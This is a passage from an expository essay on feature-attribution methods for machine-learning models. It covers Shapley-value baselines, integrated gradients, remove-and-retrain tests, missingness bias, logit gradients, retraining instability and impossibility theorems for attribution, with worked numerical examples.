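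The causal argument is better than the experiment that accompanies it. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to smartphone motion data and found that unconditional draws came closer to the true attributions. But they had defined the true attribution as weight times distance from the average, which is exactly what unconditional draws give for a linear model, so the result was almost guaranteed.

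Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten inputs with their averages, starting with the highest ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result too follows mostly from arithmetic, because resetting an input in a model of this kind changes the log-odds by exactly its interventional share. They called interventional explanations "true to the model".

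In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, including some that affect the response. Conditional values spread credit back over the group and recovered more of the 40, which they called being "true to the data". They got a similar benefit by fitting a less sparse model and using interventional values, which took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

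Because conditional values spread credit across related inputs, they can change when we list an input the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the list of inputs for the conditional method, it received credit and the other inputs lost some. In the copied-input case, x₁ has a share of 1 when listed alone, 1/2 when one copy is also listed, and 1/3 when two are, although the model stays the same. Conditional values measure how much information each input provides about the output, which depends on the other inputs listed.

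An auditor may want this. If a lender removes race from its model but keeps postcode, a conditional value for race may reveal that the output still varies with race. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over whether such indirect influence should count. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find the substitute variable. Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better argument on how much an input contributed within the model.

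The drawback of their definition is that it runs the model on cases that never happen. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. In the copied-input case, the value for x₂ alone depends on inputs such as (−1, 1). A second model, 11x₁ − 10x₂, gives the same output as x₁ on every input that occurs. Conditional draws give each input a share of 1/2 in both models. For the second model, interventional draws give x₁ a share of 11 and x₂ a share of −10. Those shares correctly describe how that model would respond if the two inputs ever differed, which an engineer worried about corrupted data would want to know. They seem less useful to an applicant whose two entries always match.

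### Zero can mean black or white

Fixed baselines avoid the argument about distributions, but a value such as zero still represents something in the input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built two networks to classify handwritten digits. The first receives pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second receives the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so its values run from −1 (black) to 0 (white). The second network has the same weights as the first, but the constants in its first layer are changed to cancel the shift. The networks give identical predictions for every picture, and both are right 98.3% of the time.

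In a one-pixel version, the first network computes 3x, where x is 0 for black and 1 for white, and the second computes 3(x′ + 1), where x′ = x − 1. Both output 3 for a white pixel. With a baseline of zero, that pixel gets an attribution of 3 in the first network and 0 in the second, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. For the same reason, integrated gradients with a zero baseline produced different heatmaps for the digit networks. The heatmaps matched when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data.

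Kindermans and colleagues then made that baseline fail too. They added a faint picture to every image, instead of subtracting the same number everywhere, and again adjusted the network to cancel the change. When they built the picture from a drawing of a cat, integrated gradients highlighted a cat as the explanation for the network's classification of a digit. One method they tested, PatternAttribution, was unaffected because it takes its reference from how the data vary.

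They conclude that many attribution methods are unreliable. That seems too harsh on integrated gradients, which depends on the baseline only through the difference x − b and the points between b and x. If we add the cat to the baseline as well as to the data, the two networks get identical attributions again. They disagreed because the baseline was specified as a number, without saying what it depicts. Specifying that it depicts black makes the attributions match, but it doesn't make black a good way to represent an absent input. Integrated gradients gives no credit to a pixel that equals its baseline, so with a black baseline the black parts of a penguin get none.

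### Blanked inputs and extrapolation

A black rectangle covering part of a photograph is still input to a network, and if the training photographs had no such rectangles, the network has to extrapolate. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters using ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of the intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

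Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost percentage points, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still in them. The first drop alone would have suggested that the missing pixels carried nearly all of it. The original network's accuracy collapsed largely because the altered pictures were unlike any in its training.

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and train new networks on the result. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are removed at random. On three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a gradient variant called guided backpropagation all did worse than random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared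 and VarGrad, did far better.

These rankings are weaker evidence than the 0.5% and 63.53% figures, because the retrained network is not the one whose attributions are being tested. Suppose a model computes f = x₁, and a second input x₂ is a copy of x₁. A correct attribution identifies x₁. If we delete x₁ and retrain, the new model can use x₂ and perform just as well, so ROAR would give the correct attribution a poor score until x₂ was deleted too. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs cause this problem, and they test several levels of removal to detect it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness.

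Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this extrapolation by blacking out square patches of ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembles. When a quarter of the picture was blacked out, most of the network's new predictions were unrelated to the original subject. They named this effect missingness bias.

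The bias also affected explanations. LIME is an attribution method that switches regions of a picture off in many combinations and fits a simple additive model to the outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight colours for "off" and found that the top-ranked regions for pairs of colours agreed barely more than random explanations did. They also blacked out the top-ranked regions, a common test of whether an explanation is right. Predictions changed at about the same rate whether the ranking came from LIME on that network, came from LIME on a different network, or was random.

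Vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of separate patches, behaved much better. Jain and colleagues could drop patches without replacing them. The transformer kept its original prediction after losing large parts of the picture, and when the prediction did change, it changed to something related. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest for that transformer flipped its predictions faster than removing the top regions from any rival ranking. LIME's results could no longer vary with the fill colour, because dropping patches doesn't require one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast with ResNet-50.

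So the architecture can supply only part of a definition of absence, because a transformer that accepts a smaller set of patches may still treat that set in ways its training never tested. Training on damaged pictures is another remedy, and it reduced the bias in ResNet-50 considerably, but the problem persists in practice. In the medical scans shown in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking regions away from a tumour pushed the model towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. An attribution computed from those scans would credit ordinary tissue with the diagnosis.

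### Taking a word out of a sentence

Deleting a word from a text and closing the gap can change the meaning of what remains. If we delete "not" from "the film was not good", we get a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so we end up comparing the original review with a different one. Deletion also moves every later token to a new position. For that reason *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps the token in place and blocks other positions from attending to it. For a model that takes both pictures and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces each removed word with a padding token and each removed part of the picture with a blurred patch.

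Another method, ReAgent, replaces a word with plausible alternatives and measures how the probability of the next token changes. This resembles conditional draws and keeps the text realistic, but the score depends on the program that generates the alternatives. The word "not" gets a large score if the program replaces it with "very" and "quite", but a small one if the program replaces it with "never".

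*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluation results depend on whether one masks or replaces tokens, and that only tests with the same kind of removal are comparable. Using the same kind of removal makes comparisons between methods fair, but it doesn't establish which kind counts as absence for the model. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs avoid the question by training their model with a mask token that stands for missing text.

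### "Compared with what?"

A natural reply is that the person asking already has a baseline in mind, so the analyst doesn't choose one arbitrarily. Janzing and colleagues write that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after we specify what the input should have been instead. On this view, an input's share of the output depends on the baseline in the same way that the distance to Paris depends on the starting point, and this doesn't make it subjective.

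This works very well for some questions. If an applicant asks why her score fell since last month, the baseline is last month's form. If she asks why the bank refused her and accepted her brother, the baseline is her brother's form. Both baselines are real inputs, so running the model on them involves no filler or extrapolation. The intermediate inputs can still be unrealistic. If she bought a house during the month, a Shapley calculation will also run the model on a form with a mortgage and no house. Her question also determines only which two forms to compare, not how to divide the effect of an interaction among the features involved.

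Other questions only partly determine the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who wants to know what she could change. For features she can't change, such as age, they set the baseline to her own values, so those features get an attribution of zero. That is sensible, but it doesn't determine what to compare her income with: the average, the lowest income that would have passed, or what she might realistically earn next year. The US rules on refusal notices don't specify this either.

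Sundararajan and Najmi also accept that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than the others, and they suggest averaging over many. Someone who asks which words in a prompt led a chatbot to its answer usually has this problem, because she has no other prompt in mind. To take an average, she has to choose a set of prompts, such as everything the chatbot's users typed last week, questions on the same subject, or rewordings of her own. Each set gives a well-defined attribution, but nothing in her question or in an ordinary chatbot determines which set to use.

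## What training fixes and what it leaves free

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that training rewards only prediction. Models with the same predictions can have different gradients, so the loss does not indirectly determine attributions by fixing the gradients. A model with two inputs shows why the gradients can differ.

### The part of a logit that cancels

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

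pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Adding any function of the input, g(x), to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The loss stays the same too, so no amount of data could favour one version over the other. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that logit gradients can have any structure without affecting how a model classifies.

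Suppose a model that tells cats from dogs has a cat logit of 2x₁ and a dog logit of 0. Adding 5x₂ to both gives a second model, with logits 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. At (1, 1), the logits are 2 and 0 in the original model and 7 and 5 in the altered one, but both models give "cat" a probability of 0.88. The gradient of the cat logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5). Because the logits are additive, leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the same attributions. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₂'s share of the cat logit is 0 in the original model and 5 in the altered one. An explanation based on the altered cat logit would therefore present x₂ as the main reason for "cat", although x₂ has no effect on any probability.

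Language models have the same freedom. Their logits are ℓ_y = h·W_y, so adding one vector c to every W_y adds h·c to every logit and changes no probability, as long as the model doesn't use those vectors elsewhere. Plain gradient descent leaves the average of the vectors W_y at its random starting value, because its updates to them always sum to zero. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls the average towards zero, though people didn't adopt it to make attributions meaningful.

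Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, by adding the same term to every logit. The term was 10 times the summed activity in the top-left position of one of the network's last layers. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to locate the part of a picture associated with a class. The logit heatmaps for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the top-left corner, while heatmaps made from the probabilities didn't change. Further training wouldn't remove the term, because the loss doesn't depend on it, and Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could plant such a change in a public model without anyone noticing. They added the term deliberately, so we can't tell from their examples how large the shared part of the logits becomes in ordinary training.

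Explaining a quantity in which g cancels solves this problem. The cat logit minus the dog logit is 2x₁ in both models, and both give the same probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret call logits "meaningless on their own", which seems right, but the differences between logits contain all the information that the probabilities do.

With more than two classes, someone still has to choose which difference between logits to explain. If a photo app's logits for wolf, dog and truck are 2x₁, x₂ and 0, wolf's lead over truck is 2x₁ and its lead over dog is 2x₁ − x₂. The second input counts against wolf in the comparison with dog but is irrelevant in the comparison with truck. Explaining probabilities instead avoids this choice, but when the model is already confident, small changes to the input hardly affect them. The gradient of the loss is also close to zero for such inputs, and Srinivas and Fleuret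 point out that random variation from training can easily dominate it.

Training constrains the gradient of the loss almost as little as the gradient of a logit. Adding a ripple of height ε and frequency m to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as εm. With a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10. A leave-one-out score computed from the same loss would change by at most 0.002. Comparing two outputs is therefore much safer than taking a slope, provided that training constrained both outputs.

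### Changes the data never test

Training often doesn't determine a model's attributions. If x₁ = x₂ in all the data, the three functions in this table make identical predictions on it. Explaining probabilities or logit differences doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the functions themselves differ when x₁ ≠ x₂.

| Function | Gradient | Change if both inputs rise by 0.1 | Change if only x₁ rises by 0.1 |
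|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If two inputs always have the same value in the training data, the data determine how the output responds when both change together, but not when only one does. Exact copies are rare in practice, but neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same value. Each component of a gradient measures how the output responds when one pixel value changes by itself. Photographs hardly ever differ in that way, so the training data do little to constrain many of those components.

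Training still selects one function. Suppose gradient descent fits w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to data in which both inputs always equal the correct output. Since the inputs are equal, every update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training stops when they add up to 1. If the weights start at (0, 0), they finish at (0.5, 0.5), but if they start at (0.6, −0.2), they finish at (0.9, 0.1). The training procedure therefore supplies structure that the loss doesn't, contrary to the sceptic's third premise. In this case, though, the structure comes from the starting values, which are usually random.

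The loss didn't determine the gradient of the trained model 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, but the model still has one. It is (0.9, 0.1), which anyone can confirm by changing one input at a time. However, we lose a reason to expect the gradient to line up with whatever makes the prediction correct.

### Why gradients look meaningful anyway

In image classifiers, gradients often do pick out the object, which is puzzling if they could have been anything. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by treating the classifier as an accidental model of pictures. We can use its logits to define a joint probability for a picture x and a class i:

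p(x, i) = exp(ℓᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax formula. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of the cat logit points in the direction in which x becomes more probable as a picture of a cat. The free function g fits in here too. It makes a picture more or less probable for all classes alike, and classification never tests how common a picture is. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful to the extent that this implicit model resembles the real distribution of pictures.

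They tested it with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a training term, called score matching, that moves the implicit model towards the real distribution. Another had a term that moves it away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. To check the effect, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient to raise a class's logit, and had a separately trained classifier label the results.

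| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With a gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the picture's average value. The networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty lost the least accuracy, and the one trained with reversed score matching lost the most. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training would produce a decent model of pictures, or why the gradient penalty, which doesn't refer to the distribution, beat score matching in the first check. They acknowledge both gaps.

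Some of the difference in the pixel test could have come from robustness to damaged pictures, so Srinivas and Fleuret ran it again on the standard network alone, choosing the pixels with each of the four networks' gradients in turn. Gradients from the networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty identified the unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. These better gradients therefore probably reflect what such pictures have in common more than how the standard network works. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

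### Gradients before and after adversarial training

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with large gradients are the informative ones. Their test, DiffROAR, is a variant of the remove-and-retrain test ROAR. It ranks each picture's pixels by gradient size and makes two new datasets, one with only the top k% of pixels and one with only the bottom k%. It then trains a new network on each dataset and subtracts the bottom-k% accuracy from the top-k% accuracy. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a positive score means that pixels with large gradients are better for predicting the label than pixels with small ones.

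They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from pictures altered slightly in whatever way most increases the loss. The standard networks had positive scores on photographs of house numbers and did about as well as a random ranking on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, their scores were negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative. The adversarially trained networks did well on all four datasets. On house numbers, with k at 10%, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard networks, and stronger alterations during training produced higher scores. Gradients of the loss gave the same pattern, so the softmax shift can't explain it.

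DiffROAR, like ROAR, relies on retrained networks, so Shah and colleagues also made pictures for which they knew the correct attribution. Each picture had two blocks, one above the other. One block, placed randomly at the top or bottom, contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the label. The other contained the same meaningless pattern in every picture. Trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

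The gradient for one picture also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage and prove that it can occur in an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer. In that network, the gradient is equally large in every block that could have held the signal.

The standard network's gradient seems to correctly measure how sensitive the logit is to small changes in the pattern, but few people would want to know that here. The network has to respond to strokes in either position, so such changes may well move its logit. It is more natural to ask whether the prediction depended on the pattern. Blanking out the pattern tests this, and almost always shows that it did not. So an attribution was available for these networks, but the gradient was the wrong way to compute it.

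Adversarial training probably helps because it tests the network on inputs missing from the original data. In the example with x₁ = x₂, an alteration of total length ε can change w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by up to ε√(w₁² + w₂²). The largest change is 2.24ε for 2x₁ − x₂, ε for x₁, and 0.71ε for the even split, so adversarial training favours the even split. If the limit is instead ε for each input separately, the largest change is 3ε for 2x₁ − x₂ and ε for both x₁ and the even split. Training then disfavours 2x₁ − x₂ but doesn't favour either of the other two over the other. Adversarial training can therefore settle some of what the loss left free, but the outcome depends on which alterations the trainer allows. It also produces a different network, whose tidier gradients don't explain the old network's predictions.

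### Equally good models with different attributions

The functions x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ are a small example of the Rashomon effect, the existence of many models that predict equally well but work differently. The term comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, and the statistician Leo Breiman brought it into machine learning in 2001. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best.

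Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. When they varied all three on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. They then took pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same example and compared the features ranked highest in their attributions. Networks with similar accuracy could have different attributions. On tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied, as the two-weight example would lead us to expect. They caution that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

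Attributions can vary even without retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeatedly ran Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, on the same trained model. On one credit dataset, two runs with random sampling disagreed about the top feature in 42.9% of comparisons. This is estimation error, which a larger sample should reduce. Differences between retrained models remain even if we calculate every Shapley value exactly.

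### A four-line impossibility proof

A preprint from May 2026 makes a much stronger claim about retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, who describe themselves as independent researchers, argue that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
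- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Total: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. The preprint's word is "complete", but this has nothing to do with shares adding up to an output.

The proof assumes that training can produce two models, f and f′, where j has a higher attribution than k in f and a lower one in f′.

1. A total ranking has to put one of the two features first. Say it is j.
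2. A stable ranking then also puts j first for f′.
3. A ranking that is faithful to f′ has to put k first.
4. These requirements contradict each other, so no such ranking exists.

The proof is valid, but its assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If two models rank two features in opposite orders, no single order can match both. The paper acknowledges that the proof is deliberately simple. The paper's check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, confirms the logic but can't establish how often retrained models disagree.

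The paper supports this with a theoretical argument and a survey. In theory, if two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them in a good model gives an equally good model with the attributions swapped. Correlation alone isn't enough to make the order of two features unstable. In the paper's tests on Lending Club loans, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never became unstable, because age contributed about three times as much.

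The survey covered 77 public datasets. For each, it trained 20 models with XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and changed only the random seed. It ranked features by their average absolute Shapley value over up to 500 cases, so the rankings measure overall importance, not importance to single outputs. A dataset counted as unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in their less common order in at least 3 of the 20 runs (more than 10%). By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable.

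The preprint's introduction says the most important feature changed in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. A dataset counted toward the 68% if it had even one unstable pair of features, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more features had more chances to contain such a pair, and the rate was 35% for those with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The preprint also gives the survey's power to detect a 10% rate of reversal as about 60% in one place and 32% in another.

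Some of the paper's other experiments are more informative. On a standard breast-cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance reversed in 48% of comparisons between retrained XGBoost models. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with several correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of the refused applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal from at least one of 25 retrained models. Another experiment separated the effect of retraining from sampling error by comparing 20 retrained neural networks with 20 runs of Kernel SHAP on one fixed network. In the breast-cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across the retrained networks, compared with 11% across the repeated runs.

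No independent replication of the survey seems to have appeared by October 2026, but other work has found related effects. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five most important of 47 features across retrained models. It measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists with four features in common score 0.67. The average was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a neural network. Between different types of model it was 0.44, although their accuracies were within four percentage points. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that tree-based and linear models could give different Shapley values even when their predictions agreed. Retraining can clearly change attributions, but these results don't confirm the figure of 68%.

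Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the absolute Shapley values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be told apart. They claim that this brings the rate of reversals below 1%, which it did on synthetic data. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, the rate was 44.8% with single models and still 29.8% with averages of 25. It fell to zero with averages of 50, but the pool contained only 50 models, so apparently only one such average was possible.

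### Which claims retraining can refute

Suppose a medical researcher trains one model and reports that the perimeter of a cell nucleus matters more than its area for diagnosing cancer. If retraining reverses the order about half the time, this model's ranking is almost no evidence for her claim. She is using the model to learn about tumours, so she would do better to average over many retrained models and report that the two features are roughly tied. *RoSHAP* (2026) has a similar aim. It ranks features by how their Shapley values vary over many resamples of the data, and reports that this is better than a single run at identifying the features that really matter.

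But the loan applicant's refusal notice concerns the model used to refuse her. If that model is f = x₁, then x₁ accounts for its output, even if a retrained model would compute x₂. Averaging the two models' attributions would give each input half the credit, although her lender's model doesn't use x₂. Caraker and colleagues accept that their theorem concerns the set of possible models and that one fixed model has a reproducible ranking.

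She could still complain that the reason she received depended on a random seed. That is a fair objection to the lender's choice of model, but it doesn't show that the notice misdescribes the model. The dependence on the seed matters more if she treats the notice as advice. If she spends a year improving x₁ and the lender retrains before she reapplies, the new model may not use x₁. "Improve x₁ and you'll be accepted next year" is a claim about the lender's training recipe, and the Rashomon effect counts against it.

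Models with equal scores on held-out data can also make different predictions once in use. Caraker and colleagues connect their result with this problem, which Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification in a 2022 paper. The functions x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable only while the two inputs match. If the inputs differ after deployment, at most one of the functions can still be right, and an attribution that correctly describes the deployed model would show which input the model relies on.

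Removing randomness from training can also make a ranking stable, but only by hiding the alternative rankings, without learning anything more about the world. When Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings whatever the seed. Training on different random subsets of the data brought the instability back, with 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when XGBoost did the sampling itself.

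## Whether attributions predict what a model does

Suppose a lender never retrains its model and correctly calculates how much each entry on an application contributes to the score. An applicant learns that her income contributed 12 points. Earning a little more may still not raise her score, and an entry with a contribution of zero may still affect it, although she will probably conclude the opposite.

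In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of model, inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions can be no better than guessing if the attribution method is complete and linear, as Shapley values and integrated gradients are. Completeness and linearity are compatible, despite the paper's title, since both methods satisfy them. Unlike the impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues, this result concerns what someone can infer about a single model from its attributions.

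### Choosing between two behaviours

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an attribution as someone running a statistical test. She chooses an input and a range around its current value, such as incomes within £1,000 of her own. She has two hypotheses about the output within that range, for example that it rises with income and that it falls with income. She sees the attributions but not the model, and she can use any rule to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis, even one that involves tossing a coin.

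Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the model for which her rule does worst. If she ignored the attributions and rejected the first hypothesis with probability τ, her specificity would be 1 − τ and her sensitivity τ. The theorem is that every rule based on the attributions satisfies

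specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so none of them is guaranteed to do better than ignoring the attributions.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include models that follow each hypothesis inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models aren't, and a linear model's behaviour can be inferred from its attributions.

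The proof works by building models that have the same attribution but behave differently. Each model in this table has one input, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and its graph joins the points shown with straight lines.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
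| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

With a single input, completeness makes the attribution equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Models A and B therefore have the same attribution, but raising the input slightly raises A's output and lowers B's. If we give both models further inputs that they ignore, those inputs get zero attribution, so the full lists still match. Any advice based on the lists alone has to be the same for both models. Conversely, models A and C behave identically between 0.9 and 1.1 but have different attributions. C's attribution is zero although its output rises with the input in this range.

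The gradient at 1 is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably show whether a model responds to small enough changes, while complete and linear methods still can't. Those methods depend on the output at the baseline, which is unrelated to how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. An attribution of 1 correctly gives the increase in output from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as the model's response to small changes around 1.

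Researchers make this mistake in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. The theorem may not strictly cover this case, because it requires inputs with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. But the inference is still unsafe. For example, the model x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ outputs 0 at (1, 1) and both Shapley values are 0, yet setting either input to zero changes the output to 1.

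### Do ordinary networks behave this badly?

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, which is much weaker than showing that they usually do. Specificity and sensitivity are both defined by the worst case, so a rule that worked for nearly every model could still have no better guarantee than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training on real data may produce models with extra structure that makes attributions more informative.

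They also prove a result about averages over models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They use the sign of the attribution at x = 1 to guess whether the output is rising or falling there. The guess is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models if the baseline values average zero and their nth powers average between 1/2 and 1. The paper states only the condition on the nth powers, which isn't enough. With n = 2 and a fixed baseline of 0.8, that condition holds but the guess is wrong for only about 2% of the models, so a baseline close to the current value can make the sign quite informative.

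Their experiments are better evidence about ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including credit approvals, wine origins and CIFAR-10 photographs. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the feature had an unusually strong effect.

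Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular datasets, but on pictures every method was close to guessing. The failures on tabular data seem more important, because the picture tests used single pixels and people usually read a heatmap by region.

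### Running the model again

Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would raise the score can enter a higher income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for the question of whether a feature affects the output at all. Suppose the output never changes faster than a rate L, and we try n random values of the feature within a distance δ. If the feature has no effect, we never raise a false alarm. If it can change the output by ε, the probability that we notice is

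1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, each try succeeds with probability of about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and by the paper's estimate, 90% detection takes roughly 20,000 runs.

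This is usually better than an attribution when someone has a specific question. But if a hospital's cancer detector relies on a timestamp in the corner of its X-rays, the staff may never think to ask about timestamps. Many people use heatmaps to look for such problems.

### Planting the right answer

Some researchers have tested that hope by training networks whose correct attribution they know in advance. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) started with photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They replaced the species labels with random positive or negative ones, so nothing in the original pictures could predict the new labels. They then altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or a blur, so a network could beat chance only by using the alteration.

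The random labels matter because a network may not use a planted clue when another is available. An earlier test placed dogs and birds on different backgrounds, on the assumption that the network used the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also do well from the animals alone.

They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. Almost all of the attribution for those networks should have fallen in the altered area. SHAP did best of the five methods, but when the altered area covered 40% of the picture, it put an average of only 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better than its absence, although its absence was the evidence for the other class.

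A target of 100% is a little too strict, because high accuracy constrains a network's decisions more than its exact logits. Suppose a watermark adds 10 to a logit, and 30,000 other pixels each add or subtract 0.0001 and mostly cancel out. Zhou and colleagues sum absolute values, so the other pixels would contribute 3 to the total and the watermark's share would be 77%, even though the decision depends entirely on the watermark. This probably doesn't explain all the failures, since the results also varied a lot with the type of alteration.

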